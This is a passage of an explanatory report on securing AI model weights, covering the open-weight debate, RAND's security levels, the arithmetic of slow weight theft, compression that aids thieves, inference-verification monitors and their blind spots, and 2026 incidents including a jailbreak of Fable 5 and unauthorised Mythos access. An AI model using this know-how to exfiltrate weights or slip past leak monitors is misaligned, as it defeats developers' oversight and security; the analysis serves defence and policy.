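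American companies objected in two letters. On 22 July the Little Tech Association and 179 start-ups wrote that nearly half of the start-ups they had surveyed built products directly on Chinese open-weight models, and that a full ban would put many of them out of business. The survey came from a group campaigning against the ban, so the exact share deserves some caution. But Huxiu also cites a measure that puts Chinese models at up to 46% of American token use, which suggests the dependence is real.

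Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published the second letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on 24 July. They warned that premature restrictions on open-weight models could weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Although the dispute was about banning Chinese models, the letter defended open weights in general. A rule that also discouraged American companies from publishing weights would leave foreign users with mainly Chinese models to choose from.

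Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers. James pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had already released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. OpenAI, which does sell such access, signed later, as TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported. Anthropic had not signed by 28 July. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

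On 29 October, EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* still presented the letter as a current appeal. A few days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A ban would mainly restrain law-abiding users, as the takedown requests against LLaMA did. It could still reduce American companies' dependence on a foreign supplier and keep cloud companies from offering the model to customers who lack suitable hardware. These are reasonable aims, but they concern trade and the security of supply more than preventing misuse.

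### The case for publishing weights

The strongest argument for open weights is that outsiders can check a developer's claims. A researcher who can only send questions to a hosted model sees its answers but not the calculations behind them, and has to trust that the company is serving the model it described. With the weights, the researcher can examine the calculations, retrain the model and repeat earlier experiments. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published the models from *Deep Ignorance*, and Rosati and colleagues used them to challenge its findings. The release of DeepSeek R1 likewise let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

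Open weights also limit the power of a few companies. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says the July letter argued that a handful of closed models would create single points of failure. A customer of a hosted service has to accept its price and rules, and eventually its withdrawal, whereas someone who has the weights can keep using the same version for years.

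Privacy is another benefit, since a hospital or law firm can keep its records on its own computers. Open models also help people defend against hackers, as one did for Hugging Face after the break-in. The letter argued that if attackers already use capable AI, defenders need models of comparable strength.

### The case for holding them back

The letter also acknowledged "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot control published weights and nobody can easily trace modified versions. Casper and colleagues give an example of serious harm, which the LLaMA case lacked. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who use them don't have accounts with a company, so a company cannot stop them by closing their accounts.

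The developer of an open model lacks the logs that a hosted service would provide, so it may learn of misuse only from the victims or the police. If it then publishes a safer version, even honest companies may not bother to switch. The developer also cannot make users keep a watermark that identifies a picture or text as AI-generated.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is notable because Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety group. It recommends judging an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from it. Most users could not make this version, but one capable group could retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else. For the same reason, the framework sets a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open models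 than for hosted ones.

Developers need not keep every model closed. Withholding a model that only matches what people can already download prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of publishing it. Tse and colleagues would let developers publish such models after fairly light checks and concentrate the strictest testing on those that would exceed the closed frontier. They also recommend taking society's defences into account, so that a model too dangerous to publish this year might become acceptable once, for example, companies that make DNA reliably screen their orders.

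For models between these extremes, they recommend releasing access in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, citing its potential for both helpful and harmful uses. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published them, Z.AI could still have decided not to. But hosted use mostly shows how people misuse a model with its safeguards in place. To learn what others could do with the weights, a developer that releases in stages still has to retrain the model for harmful uses itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

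## RAND's security levels and the effort to keep weights secret

How hard it is for a developer to keep its weights private depends on who wants a copy. Ordinary precautions stop most amateurs, but an intelligence agency can spend years on the task and use software flaws nobody else knows about. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), divides attackers into five classes and describes the protection a developer needs against each. Companies, critics and officials now often discuss the security of AI models in terms of the report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

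### How RAND made the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, although the report's conclusion says 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

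With their help, the researchers compiled 38 routes an attacker could take to a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, while others involve bribery, compromised suppliers, an armed break-in or distillation. RAND included a route if it found a real attack of that kind, if several experts vouched for such attacks that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely to work.

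The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and revised the scores over several rounds. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic security. If a route scored above 1 for some class of attacker, RAND added defences against it at the matching security level. Eight routes seemed infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for the stronger ones, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

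These scores are informed guesses, and RAND thinks they may be too low. Many of the national security experts said that most of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew of had never become public. Such intruders often stay in a network undetected for years.

### SL1 to SL5

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Some of the measures it adds |
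|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
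| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state considers most important | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

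RAND defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the others. A system at a lower level "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model both seem to have come from people with permission to hold the files. At SL3, a company gives fewer people access to the weights and has them work through software that lets them use the model but makes copying it difficult.

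The extra layers matter because any single one may fail. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, independently of the others, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. Real layers are rarely so independent, since a stolen administrator account may open several.

RAND offered the levels as guidance and left companies to decide which one a model needs, but some laws now impose their own security duties.

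### The weakest route

Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another, because many kinds of attack can each reach the weights on their own. If an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding by hacking and a 30% chance by bribing an employee, and tries both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99 × 0.70, or 30.7%. Perfect protection against hacking would reduce this only to 30%, while halving the risk from bribery would reduce it to about 16%.

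Forgotten copies of the weights are a common weakness. RAND lists five settings in which a company may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service and machines run by another organisation. Excellent security around the public service is little help if a researcher has left a copy on a less secure server. At SL2 and above, RAND therefore wants companies to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

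### Keeping a working model online

The safest place for weights is a machine with no connection to the outside world. A developer can keep a spare copy there, but the copy used to serve customers has to be on a machine that receives their questions and sends back replies. In 2024 RAND did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It judged SL5 "currently not possible" and said that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

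RAND's SL5 design keeps all copies of the weights, except those in production use, on an isolated network, under rules that stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. A developer can therefore isolate a model most completely before release, when only its own staff need it. This slows research, because staff can no longer work on the model from wherever they like.

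### What the experts disagreed about

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They argued over details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed about what was possible at SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

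They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company had to cut the number to a few dozen at most. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worth the cost. As a compromise, RAND suggests giving people access only through restricted software, which reduces the risk from each additional user.

There was overwhelming agreement that modern, well-run basic security is important and that confidential computing is the next step. Confidential computing protects data even while a chip is working on it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. In mid-2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use with AI models.

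### SL5 in 2026

In a 2025 essay for IFP, an American think tank, members of the RAND team wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. They estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and recommended starting with small pilot sites that would run models but not train them.

Two publications from 2026 describe how companies or governments could build such facilities. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March and published in May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list the measures that take longest to prepare. They imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wants frontier companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding they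 need it. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept on this network in "enclaves", each of which occupies a single building and runs only approved software. A physical limit on the data leaving an enclave is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Staff would have to move anything over that limit on encrypted storage devices. Companies that spread a training run over several sites might find this unworkable, and Thiergart and colleagues list the problem as an open question.

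They also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The hardware isn't ready either. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs are not built to withstand physical tampering. New protections take years to design, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will not have them in time.

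The SL5 network is for developing and training models and using them internally, not for serving the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research, and they expect such models to be worth more inside the company than on sale. Keeping models internal partly avoids the difficulty RAND identified in 2024, because a model that no customer uses doesn't have to be online. It also means that the best-protected models would be the ones regulators know least about.

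RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) deals with models that have finished training. It describes an SL5 building that keeps parts of the system strictly apart, connected by devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would check the most important components with mathematical proofs. RAND now says that such a centre could be built with proven technology, but it would have limited connections, software that rarely changes and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

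This is real but limited progress since 2024. The August report still recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so its claim that the centres are feasible is an engineering judgement that has not been tested by attacking a finished building. A company with millions of customers also could not run its main product this way.

The American government has begun work on standards too. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, links the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agenda for a NIST workshop the same month (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and on a "RAND SL3 Standard".

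### How secure the companies are now

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If this is right, they can resist most criminals and insiders but not a determined state. This is an outsider's estimate, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details needed to check it.

Anthropic uses its own scale. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that in May 2025 the company began applying protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, starting with Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that under Anthropic's revised policy, ASL-3 protections still apply to its models and security must now cover insiders. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the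 chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at the companies that host its weights and probably could not. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' computers, so its weights are at most as safe as those companies make them. The paper does not claim that anyone has taken the weights. The case still illustrates RAND's point about the weakest route, because Anthropic cannot fix a weakness in another company's data centre by improving its own software.

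The 2025 essay for IFP strongly criticised the other companies' public commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for a similar danger. According to the essay, the commitments were weak because a company bears only part of the harm a theft would cause, and heavy spending on security puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that spend less.

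### The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal business systems through flaws in other companies' software. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

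Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that the same researchers had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company blocked the access the same day.

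The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether it was allowed. Anthropic has a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, but it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

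The intruders failed to get in through Anthropic's own software but succeeded through its suppliers' software, as one would expect from RAND's argument about separate routes. Unauthorised users had also reached one of Anthropic's restricted models through a contractor in April. The separation between business systems and weights apparently held, but that is limited evidence about how safe the weights are. Cathedral got into the business systems in under a day and did not need to stay hidden for months. A state that wanted the weights could have used the same access as a starting point.

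### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Meeting transcripts and internal messages can be valuable to a rival even if they contain no weights, because they may describe a better way of training that the rival can use on its own chips. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. Yildirim describes a more recent case in which a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

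RAND's 2024 report left such knowledge out because it is harder to protect than weights. A model's design is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in July, identifies 44 ways to obtain this knowledge, again in nine categories, and defines five security levels to match the same classes of attacker.

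The main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge so that no one person or system holds all of it and a single breach reveals only part. At the lower security levels, this is mostly good office practice. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive background checks and restrictions on remote work and travel. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues will probably make slower progress, so a company could lose some of its lead by protecting it this way.

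Securing the weights offers limited protection, because a rival that learns the developer's training methods can avoid many failed experiments when it trains its own model.

### The arithmetic of slow theft

Weights are easier to protect than ideas in one respect, because they are large. A frontier model can take up a terabyte or more, and a sudden transfer of that much data is easy to notice. An intruder who wants to stay hidden may have to send the files out slowly, which gives the defender more time.

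Let *M* be the size of the files, *c* the factor by which the thief can compress them, and *r* the amount of data the thief can send out secretly each day. The theft takes

*T* = *M* ÷ (*c* × *r*) days.

If the defender has the same probability *p* of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days has a (1 − *p*)ᵀ chance of going unnoticed. Stealing a 1 TB model at 5 GB a day takes 200 days, so with *p* = 1% the chance is 13%. If the thief can compress the files 16-fold, the theft takes 12.5 days and the chance rises to 88%.

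| Secret transfer per day | Compression | Days needed | Chance of escaping if *p* = 1% | Chance of escaping if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | None | 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 GB | None | 200 | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 5 GB | 16-fold | 12.5 | 88% | 53% |
| 0.5 GB | 16-fold | 125 | 28% | 0.2% |

A thief's chance of remaining hidden falls exponentially with time, so slowing a theft down has a large effect once it takes months. If the daily chance of detection, *p*, is 1%, the chance of remaining hidden halves about every 69 days. Better monitoring also helps much more against a slow theft than a fast one.

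Nobody knows the value of *p*, and it is unlikely to be constant. A thief who sends more data each day finishes sooner but is probably easier to spot. A defender may also learn more about the intruder's habits over time, or get used to them and stop noticing. The calculation is most useful for comparing defences and is not a forecast.

### How much compression could help a thief

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by no more than a factor of four. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress them further. A company needs the compressed model to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

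They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They report that after 16-fold compression and repair, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 1.6%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The version they describe stored 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold compression if the original used 16 bits. They also tried a model with 7 billion weights and much less repair. At about tenfold compression, it scored 48.5% on the same test, compared with 34% for a leading standard method.

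Brown and colleagues mention compression of up to 100-fold in their abstract and suggest in the text that 160-fold may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights. These larger figures are extrapolations. The compressed weights of the 70-billion-weight model closely matched the originals, but the researchers did not repair the model and show that it still worked. They also found that larger models were easier to compress, which would make frontier developers' weights harder to protect if the trend continues.

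The paper's printed formula for the time a theft takes mistakenly multiplies the size of the model by the compression ratio instead of dividing by it. By that formula, 16-fold compression would lengthen the 200-day theft to 3,200 days. The paper's argument and conclusions are based on the correct relationship, in which compression cuts the time from months to days.

A thief would gain less from compressing some new models, because their developers have already compressed them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits each. Reducing them to 1.15 bits each would make the files only about four times smaller. Stealing them at 5 GB a day would then take about 80 days, and at *p* = 1% the thief would have a 45% chance of escaping notice. The 16-fold figure is therefore too pessimistic for a model stored this way, even if the method works equally well on it.

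### Output limits and watermarks

A limit on how much data can leave a server reduces *r* directly. With *p* = 1% and 16-fold compression, the developer of a 1 TB model would have to limit secret transfers to about 140 megabytes a day to keep the thief's chance of escape below 1%. If the developer could raise *p* to 5%, the limit could be about 700 megabytes a day.

Limiting total output is difficult because customers need the output too. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A hundred million such users would receive about 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model. Pictures, speech and video would add much more. A separate limit for each server is stricter, as long as the intruder controls only a few servers.

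RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups may be right about different systems, since a tight limit is workable for a research enclave that sends out very little but not for a popular video service.

Brown and colleagues examined three other defences: making the weights harder to compress, making them harder for an intruder to find, and marking them with a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a stolen copy. They found the watermark the most promising because it was cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark does not slow the theft, but it may deter a company that fears being caught with a rival's model. It would probably not deter a foreign intelligence agency that never intends to show the copy to anyone.

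### Checking the model's replies

A server under an intruder's control could leak data in the replies it sends to users. Inference verification checks whether each reply is what the model would have produced. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can therefore run the model again with the same prompt and seed and compare the results. Because it already has the finished reply, it can process the reply several times faster than the original server wrote it.

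The comparison is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between computers sometimes lead to a different token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated how likely each such difference was to have an innocent cause. On one model with 30 billion weights, their method reduced the data an intruder could leak while avoiding detection to less than 0.5% of the usual capacity. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

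These are the uncompressed cases in the table above, with *r* reduced from 1,000 GB a day to 5 GB. Compression can undo much of the benefit, because a thief who could compress the files 16-fold would again need only 12.5 days. A developer would therefore have to combine verification with other defences.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may be out of date by the time the copy is complete. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so a thief who needs 200 days might end up with something no better than an open-weight model they could download for free. The delay offers less protection for unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

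False alarms are the main practical problem. Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100 in their abstract but 1 in 10,000 in the main text. Either rate could produce many false alarms for a service that generates billions of tokens.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a test that collects evidence over many replies before raising an alarm. In the paper's measurements, between 41% and 87% of complete normal replies, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch with the trusted server's version, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless. The test instead looks for mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain.

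The evidence starts at 1. After each reply, the test multiplies it by 1 + λ(*A* − *q*). Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often replies in normal traffic contain one, and λ is a weight set from earlier replies. In normal traffic the average multiplier is at most 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring goes on. The full test averages seven such calculations, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and raises the alarm if the average reaches 200. Allowing for errors in *q*, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the model, the software and the kinds of prompt stay the same.

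When the attacker did not know the seed, the test detected the leak in all 1,000 simulated streams of replies for each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. The older method, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, missed all of these attacks and raised false alarms on all of the normal traffic. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who had not specified how a company should combine the warnings over time.

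An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. The new test detected all the leaks from one 32-billion-weight model at the two higher speeds tested, but only about 6% at the lowest speed. It detected none from the 30-billion-weight model on which Rinberg and colleagues had measured their 200-fold slowdown. Each stream contained only 250 replies, so longer monitoring might have caught more.

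The fastest undetected leak carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 1 TB would take about 260 trillion tokens. Even with 16-fold compression, it would take about 16 trillion, more than was used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that leaks this slow may be tolerable for weights, but that the test would not stop someone from taking a small secret. Some of the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to protect fit into a few lines of code.

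## Anthropic's restricted models in 2026

Someone can use a hosted model without permission and without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic removed a small group who were doing this with one of its most closely guarded models. In June the American government made it withdraw two newer models from everyone. Anthropic was able to cut off access both times, which Meta could not do with LLaMA, but the group in April had already used the model for two weeks.

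### Claude Mythos Preview and its uninvited users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations. It was meant only for defence, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla, for example, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

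The same day, a few people began using the model without permission. They belonged to a private Discord group that collects information about unreleased AI models. They got in through the environment of an Anthropic contractor, apparently with help from someone employed there. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

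Bloomberg revealed this on 21 April, after the group sent it screenshots and gave a live demonstration. The users had worked with the model regularly, but reportedly not for cyberattacks, and said they were curious. Anthropic replied that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published, so for two weeks Anthropic had either not noticed them or failed to stop them.

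A week later, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) put the number of users at three. The Center relayed Anthropic's assurance that the company had revoked their access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin is not independent confirmation, because the Center relied on press reports and on Anthropic. The Center also warned public bodies that suppliers' portals and preview environments are part of the risk when a developer shares a powerful model with partners.

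The harm seems to have been slight, and nobody has reported that the group obtained any weights. But the public account of what the users did comes largely from the users themselves, and the case became known because they talked to a journalist, which a spy would not have done. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. That is speculation, but the case shows that Anthropic's controls could miss an intruder for two weeks.

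### Why each partner adds a risk

Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use Mythos Preview, and thought a leak was inevitable. Suppose 2,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting in an outsider, through carelessness or on purpose. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one outsider gets in is about 86%, by the same calculation as for the recipients of LLaMA's weights.

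Unlike Meta, the developer of a hosted model can limit the damage by finding the intruder quickly. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of letting someone in, and the developer takes *d* days to cut off each intruder, the expected amount of unauthorised use is *n* × *p* × *d* days. For leaked weights, *d* has no upper limit. In this example, reducing *d* from 14 days to one reduces the expected use from 28 days to two.

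The kind of partner also matters, because some hold more than a password.

| Partner | What it has | What could get out | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer or research partner | Accounts on the hosted model | Use of the model | Close the accounts |
| Contractor | Accounts, and often internal tools or information | Use of the model, and knowledge that helps with another attack | Disconnect the contractor, but not erase the knowledge |
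| Cloud host | The computers that run the model | Use of the model, and possibly its weights | Switch off the service, but not copied weights |

RAND's list of attack routes includes suppliers for this reason. Anthropic can set strict rules on its own systems, but it depends on each contractor to apply them equally well. Its cloud hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have far better security than most contractors, but a failure at a cloud host could be more serious.

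### The Fireworks AI breach

An attack in October 2026 on Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers, shows what can happen when a supplier holds models as well as passwords. On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of its research machines, and the next day they used that provider to get into Fireworks' development systems (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

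According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, Fireworks said in its first notice that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it announced that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) adds that the second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. The revision is a reason to be cautious about any company's early assurances, including Anthropic's in April.

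Both 林 and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describe the incomplete models as weights. This comes closer to a confirmed theft of weights than anything the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found by December 2025. It probably matters much less than the theft of a frontier model would. Unfinished or partial weights may not work well, and nothing reported so far suggests that these belonged to a leading closed model. One known customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

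The damage also spread to customers' own systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alarms. The coding company Cursor traced a separate incident to a key it had given Fireworks. Customers therefore relied on Fireworks' security, which depended partly on a cloud provider that many of them had presumably never assessed.

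According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks alerted the company on the evening of 2 November, and Notion had disconnected its systems by the next morning. It then deleted its data from Fireworks. But this was ten days after the second intrusion, and the intruders had already reached transcripts of users' conversations with Notion's AI. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to change any passwords they had typed into a chat.

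Access to a hosted model can also be worth stealing in itself. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. A sudden bill that large alerts the victim, but a buyer who asked a restricted model only a few dangerous questions would leave a much smaller trace.

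### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

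The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. In the log he published (Willison, 2026), the model replied normally just before 9:58 pm and was unavailable by 9:59. The government had ended worldwide use of the model in less than five hours, without needing access to users' computers.

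The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered this a minor failure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, although it had examined the researchers' report with the government and Amazon.

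The failure is also relevant to when rules should apply. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a new way to break them within days of release. Testing during development may have removed many worse weaknesses, but somebody also had to be able to act on what outsiders found after release.

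### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Wider access to Mythos 5, including for foreign partners, still depended on talks with the government.

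Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming work. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quicker reports of jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

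It is unclear how much each of these changes mattered. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that officials did not immediately explain what had persuaded them. Anthropic has since proposed judging a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would have scored low on added ability. An agreed scale would not settle every dispute, but a government that used one would have to explain which part of a company's assessment it rejected.

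### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

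Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Commerce cited for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The export regulations allow Commerce to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But Commerce applied the order to foreigners from every country.

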